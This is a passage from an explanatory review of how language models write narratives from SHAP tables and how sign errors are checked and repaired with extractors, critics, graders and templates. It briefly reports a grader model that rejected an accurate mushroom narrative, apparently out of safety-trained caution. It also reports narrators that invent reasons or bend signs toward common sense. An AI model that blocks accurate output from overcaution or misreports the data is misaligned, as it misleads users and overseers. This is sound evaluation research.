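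This one word keeps the sign of the SHAP value without adding an invented reason. But the sentence doesn't mention the model, so the patient could take it as a medical fact about being 29. It also leaves out whether anyone knows the cause.

There may be no paradox. If most patients are in their early twenties and a few are over 60, a 29-year-old is younger than average but older than most. A slightly raised risk would then be unsurprising, and the narrative should compare the patient with the typical age instead of flagging the SHAP value's sign.

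A writer can flag an influence as surprising and still invent a reason for it. For the student with no absences, the same agent proposed the word "surprisingly" and then offered the unmeasured risk factors as the reason. A safer short flag for the diabetes patient would be: "The model treated this patient's age as slightly raising the risk, which is unexpected for someone younger than average. The reason is unknown." The second sentence should be included only if it is true.

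### When do flags become noise?

To flag a sign, a system first has to detect that people would find it surprising. Researchers have used several methods to find out what people expect. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), people assigned contributions to feature values themselves, so that the researchers could measure how well SHAP matched human intuition. Wan and colleagues inferred the counsellors' beliefs from which features led them to raise or lower the model's risk rating.

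Asking a language model, as Qu and colleagues did, is cheaper. For a SHAP table, one could ask it whether a student's lack of family support should raise or lower the predicted chance of passing, then compare the answer with the sign of the SHAP value. The prompt should leave out the SHAP value, because a language model that has seen it may come up with a reason to expect that sign. It should include the student's feature value and the average for that feature, since "do absences help?" and "does having fewer absences than average help?" have opposite answers.

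Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if surprising signs are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 signs are surprising, and the detector catches 90% of them but flags 10% of the ordinary ones too. It then flags 45 surprising signs and 95 ordinary ones, so only about a third of its flags are justified. If it flags only 2% of the ordinary signs, it produces 19 false alarms, and about 70% of its flags are justified.

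A strict threshold reduces false alarms. The system could flag the sign of a SHAP value only if the language model's confidence in the opposite sign is at least 80%, the threshold Qu and colleagues used for words that clearly contradicted intuition. It could also ignore small SHAP values, unless the prediction is so close to the decision threshold that they could change the outcome.

A teacher who reads 30 narratives with the same paragraph about family support will probably skip it by the fifth. The school could explain the pattern once in a note for teachers and keep a short flag in each narrative. The student, who reads only one narrative, should get the full explanation.

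### Whose common sense?

Whether an influence is surprising depends on the reader. The dialysis pattern may be obvious to a nurse but seem absurd to the patient. Even domain experts may not expect what a model has learned. In the apartment study, the average SHAP value had the same sign as the expert's earlier belief in only 49.6% of cases.

A word's influence can also depend on the kind of product. Qu and colleagues found that "minutes" was a positive sign in reviews of car products, where it often described a quick installation, but a negative one in reviews of pet products, which often said the product broke within minutes. Their participants all came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and people elsewhere might have judged some of the words differently.

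An organisation should therefore test its detector on the people who will read the narratives. A bank could show 50 customers a list of feature values without their SHAP values and ask whether each should raise or lower the prediction. If they disagree about a feature, the narrative shouldn't call the sign of its SHAP value surprising. "Many people would expect the opposite" is also more accurate than "surprisingly", because it doesn't imply that every reader shares the expectation.

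Common sense can also include prejudice. Bauer and colleagues warn that if a hiring system shows being female as a disadvantage, recruiters who already believe that women are less productive will become more convinced, while others will probably not change their minds. A detector based on the first group's expectations would not flag that negative influence.

It would also flag the opposite sign. In the corrected German Credit data, foreign workers were better credit risks than other borrowers. A bank that wrote "surprisingly, being a foreign worker counted in your favour" would tell the applicant that it expected foreign workers to be unreliable. For features such as sex or nationality, the system should alert a human reviewer whether the SHAP value is positive or negative, and leave words like "surprisingly" out of the applicant's narrative.

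## How can a narrator be held to the sign it was given?

A carefully worded flag doesn't help if the narrator reverses the sign in the same sentence. The best-tested remedy is to check each narrative against the SHAP table and have the narrator rewrite it. In one experiment, this removed every sign error the checker could find. Better prompts also help, and having a program write the direction words instead of the narrator could rule out most reversals.

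### Instructions and examples in the prompt

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared their usual long prompt, described earlier, with a short one that contained the same data but fewer instructions. The ranges cover four language models, each of which wrote 60 narratives per prompt:

| | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rank accuracy | 82–93% | 64–80% |
| Sign accuracy | 96–99% | 77–92% |
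| Value accuracy | 96–99% | 94–97% |

Some of the improvement in sign accuracy may come from clearer writing, because the extractor has to guess when a narrative never makes the direction clear.

Instructions work less well when the table looks absurd. The narrators that restored 15 to 31% of the inverted signs all used the long prompt.

A short prompt can also work if it asks for very little. In *Explingo*, GPT-4o only had to convert SHAP values into readable text, and a grader, also GPT-4o, rated all the narratives accurate. But they read like the table, with phrases such as "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". When the researchers added one to five hand-written examples to improve the style, the share rated accurate fell to between 78% and 82%. The grader had trouble with comparative words, which some of the examples used, and this probably explains part of the drop.

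Examples can also suggest the wrong sign. One of the hand-written examples says that a child is less likely to pass because they have no family support. If a narrator gets this example and then a table in which missing support has a value of +0.04, it might copy the negative sign from the example. The study didn't test whether narrators do this, but a developer could easily avoid the risk by including examples of both directions.

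### A loop that checks and rewrites

He and Martens kept the long prompt and added feedback. They started from the 100 narratives by DeepSeek-V3-0324 mentioned earlier, 20 each about students, football matches, borrowers, diabetes patients and stroke patients. Their full system has four parts:

1. The extractor and its checking code, described earlier, report which features have an error in rank, sign or value.
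2. The critic adds the correct answer, for example that an influence should change from negative to positive. One version is plain code, and the other uses a language model to shorten the feedback.
3. The coherence agent suggests edits that make the text flow better.
4. The narrator receives the original prompt, its last draft and all the feedback, and writes a new draft.

The simplest of the five designs has only the extractor and the narrator. Two others add a critic, and the remaining two add both a critic and the coherence agent. In the main experiments, each narrative went through at most two revisions. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, using one model at a time for every role.

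The student without family support, for whom the first draft reversed that feature's sign, is case 11 in the student data. The extractor should return −1 for family support, which the code compares with the +1 in the table. In the simplest design, the narrator is told only that the feature's sign is wrong and has to find the right one in the table. With a critic, it is also told that the influence should be positive. The extractor then checks the new draft, and the loop ends if no errors remain.

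This seems to have worked for case 11 with at least two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the simplest design with every sign correct, and case 11 is not among those that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp failed to repair.

However, the repair loop may have replaced reversed signs with invented reasons. The prompt still asks for reasons, so a narrator that corrects the sign must then explain why missing support helped. If it invents an explanation, the new draft would still pass the check.

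### Fewer wrong signs, more wrong ranks

The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A narrative counts as unfaithful if it has at least one error in rank, sign or value.

| Design | Unfaithful narratives at the start, after one revision and after two | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor only | 30, 6, 3 | 95.8% → 100% | 90.5% → 99.0% |
| Language-model critic | 30, 13, 9 | 96.0% → 99.3% | 90.5% → 96.0% |
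| Code critic | 30, 10, 8 | 95.8% → 99.8% | 90.5% → 96.0% |
| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 30, 20, 28 | 95.8% → 98.0% | 90.5% → 86.0% |
| Code critic and coherence agent | 30, 22, 25 | 95.8% → 98.5% | 90.5% → 87.8% |

The coherence agent mainly damaged the order of the features. In the fourth row, wrong signs fell from 17 to 8 out of the 400 features in each run, while wrong ranks rose from 38 to 56. In one narrative about a borrower, the agent suggested moving a sentence about other instalment plans, a negative factor, after all the positive ones. That may read better, but it hides how important the instalment plans were.

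He and Martens warn that the agent may also suggest reversing a sign to match common sense. But in another student's case, it suggested no changes and approved of how the narrative acknowledged a counterintuitive finding about family support.

Some of the damage may come from the procedure. Without the coherence agent, a narrative stops being revised once it passes the check, but with the agent, all 100 narratives went through both revisions, including the 70 or so that had been correct from the start. The narrator also received both kinds of feedback at once, so nobody repaired errors introduced by the last round of style edits. Editing for style first and checking the signs last might work better, but the researchers leave how to combine the two to future work.

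Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best without a critic, apparently because it could find the right sign in the table by itself. Some of the narratives that still failed in the critic designs were correct but vaguely worded. Other models needed more help. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 unfaithful narratives in the simplest design, ten of them because the feedback was too vague, and five with the language-model critic. Across all five models, the code critic raised sign accuracy from 94–96% to 98–100%. Accuracy with the code critic still reached 97–99% when the narratives covered eight features instead of four.

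### Errors that survived the loop

After two revisions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp still gave the wrong sign for one surprising influence in case 16 of the student data, whether it used the language-model critic or no critic. But when He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions with the code critic, they attributed none of the remaining errors in any model to a surprising influence. Correcting such an error may simply take more revisions, although most models improved little after the second.

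Most of the remaining errors came from the extractor, which reported errors in narratives that were arguably correct, usually because the wording left the ranking unclear. One football narrative said that ball possession "slightly" improved the team's odds and that its attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost, so a reader couldn't tell which mattered more.

To reduce these mistakes, the researchers had all five models extract the information and used the most common answer. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simplest design, this cut the number of unfaithful narratives from three to one but roughly tripled the cost of the experiments. Across the five designs, the vote was still wrong 18 times, and in four of those cases all five models had misread the text. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the most accurate on such difficult cases, so adding the other models' votes sometimes made its results worse.

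Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. When the sign is surprising, all five could make the same mistake and read a vague sentence as giving the expected sign.

He and Martens also chose not to study errors that the extractor missed, partly because checking every approved narrative by hand was impractical and partly because the 2024 test with shuffled SHAP values had found none. As explained earlier, that test was easy to pass. In the non-voting runs, the same model wrote and checked the text, so a sign accuracy of 100% means only that the model found no more errors in its own narratives.

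### A second model that approves or rejects

A checker can also block a bad narrative instead of repairing it. *Explingo* proposes showing users the ordinary SHAP graph whenever a narrative scores too low. Its accuracy grader agreed with human labels in 48 of 50 cases, accepting one of the 16 faulty narratives and rejecting one of the 34 correct ones. An early version regularly missed wrong directions when the feature values were right, so the researchers added an explicit instruction to check for them. They adjusted the grader on the same 50 cases, so it will probably do worse on new ones.

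One of the grader's later mistakes involved a surprising sign. A narrative correctly stated that, according to the SHAP values, having no odour and broad gills made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. The researchers speculate that safety training had made the language model cautious about mushrooms. A guardrail that repeated this mistake would hide accurate narratives because they are surprising, and in a rewriting loop it would push the narrator to reverse the sign.

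Another possible explanation is that someone may have computed the SHAP values for "edible" and labelled them "poisonous". A hand-written example for the same dataset says that these two features make a mushroom less likely to be poisonous, so this mistake would make both signs look wrong in exactly this way. The grader would then have been wrong about whether the narrative agreed with the table, but its verdict would have been a useful warning that the table was mislabelled.

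Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, used different language models for writing and checking so that they would be less likely to share errors. The best writer, gpt-oss:20b, produced 940 explanations, of which people judged 209 faulty. The best checker, qwen3:30b, classified 95.2% of the 940 correctly. The published scores imply that it accepted about 27 of the faulty ones, so faulty explanations would make up about 4% of those reaching users, down from 22%. qwen3:30b was also the worst of the three writers, so a model that makes many mistakes when writing can still be good at finding another model's mistakes.

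This is only indirect evidence about signs, because the study's SHAP explanations ranked features by overall importance without giving a direction for each case. Under the sample instructions, the checker counts any claim about direction as an error.

### Letting a program write the direction

If a program writes the direction words, the narrator has no opportunity to get them wrong. The simplest way is a fixed template:

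"Family support: no. This raised the predicted chance of passing by about 4 percentage points."

The program prints "raised" for a positive SHAP value and "lowered" for a negative one. If a developer mixes up the outcomes, every sentence will be wrong, but a single test case would reveal that. The main drawback is that ten such sentences in a row are dull. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares templated explanations with text by language models, but on how well they work as narratives, not on how accurate their signs are.

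A compromise is to let the narrator write the prose but leave a blank for each direction: "The student gets no family support, which ___ the predicted chance of passing." The program fills in the blank from the table. The rest of the sentence can still suggest the opposite direction. "Unfortunately, the student gets no family support, which raised the predicted chance" is correct but confusing, and a reader who skims may remember only the first half. The program would also have to reject words like "unfortunately" and "despite", or the narrator would have to keep the clause neutral.

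In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) show why a prompt alone may not be enough to hold a narrator to the sign. Their system predicts loan defaults and averages SHAP and LIME values. The prompt stated in words whether each of the four most important features increased or decreased the risk, and a small language model, Phi-2, wrote the explanation. One applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The narrative said the risk was "high due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and that the venture loan added to it. According to the averaged values, age, income and the purpose of the loan all lowered the risk. The size of the loan was by far the most important factor, but the narrative didn't mention it.

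Age was not among the four features in the prompt, so in that case the narrator made up an influence instead of reversing one it was given. The example is also a single narrative by a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the narrators discussed above, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks: every feature in the narrative must have been in the prompt, every direction must match, and the most important feature must appear. If a narrative fails, the system should use a fixed template instead. They say the checks need no further language model. That is doubtful for free prose, because their own example attributes the outcome to the applicant's age and income with the words "due to", which a program that looks for "increases" would miss. Checking direction is much easier if the narrator must use a few fixed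 direction words.

They also mention constrained decoding, in which a program limits the words a language model can choose as it writes. For instance, the program could allow only "raised" after "which". They haven't tested this or the fallback to a template.

Rule-based checks exist for related kinds of text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model explains which parts of an input influenced another language model. Rule-based checks confirmed 181 of 204 claims (89%). These checks measure how often the explanations are right but don't correct them.

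### Which narratives should a person review?

A person could review every narrative that keeps failing the check, but this would be inefficient. When He and Martens allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to nine revisions, 8 of the 100 narratives still failed, and 6 of those failures were extraction mistakes. A reviewer would have spent most of the time on narratives that were arguably correct, and would not have seen any reversal the extractor missed.

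It would be safer to choose the cases to check from the SHAP table, before the narrator writes anything. A program can use the kind of detector described in the previous section to mark each feature whose sign contradicts what people expect. A person then compares the narrator's sentence about each marked feature with its SHAP value.

The studies above used people mainly to validate the automatic checkers, so they don't show how many reversals a reviewer would catch. Choosing an accurate narrator leaves less to review. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend choosing language models for their faithfulness and including counterintuitive values in the tests. A developer could run such a test on a few dozen tables whose surprising signs are known in advance.

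### What agreement with the table leaves untested

All the safeguards described so far treat the SHAP table as correct, even when it isn't. In the experiment with inverted tables, some narrators restored the original signs. He and Martens's loop would have treated each restored sign as an error and prompted the narrator to reverse it. A narrative could then have received a perfect score while explaining why failing three classes helps a student.

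A stricter check would compare the text with the model itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a system that tests each claim in a draft with analysis tools. To see what happens when a language model's expectations are wrong, the researchers removed the feature that best matched those expectations and retrained the prediction model. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for random explanations:

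| | Original model | Retrained without the expected feature |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language-model explainer | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Structured system without verification | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| System with verification | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The simple explainer scored highest on the original model, probably because its expectations happened to be right. When they were wrong, its score fell close to chance, while the score of the system with verification barely changed. Verification itself added only 0.04 on the retrained model and nothing on the original one, so a developer who tests only on unsurprising cases may conclude that it is useless.

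Invented reasons are harder to check. The checker used by Mermigkis and colleagues comes closest, because it looks for causal explanations that its input doesn't support. But if it worked perfectly, it would reject nearly every narrative written with the long prompt, because that prompt asks for such explanations. *Explingo* suggests adding such explanations in future, for example that a house built in 1930 is worth more because older houses have better building materials. A rule that compares the text with the SHAP table can confirm that the year raised the predicted price, but it would accept any reason the text gave for this. The only safeguard that doesn't depend on a checker is to ask for reasons only when someone has investigated them and put the findings in the prompt.
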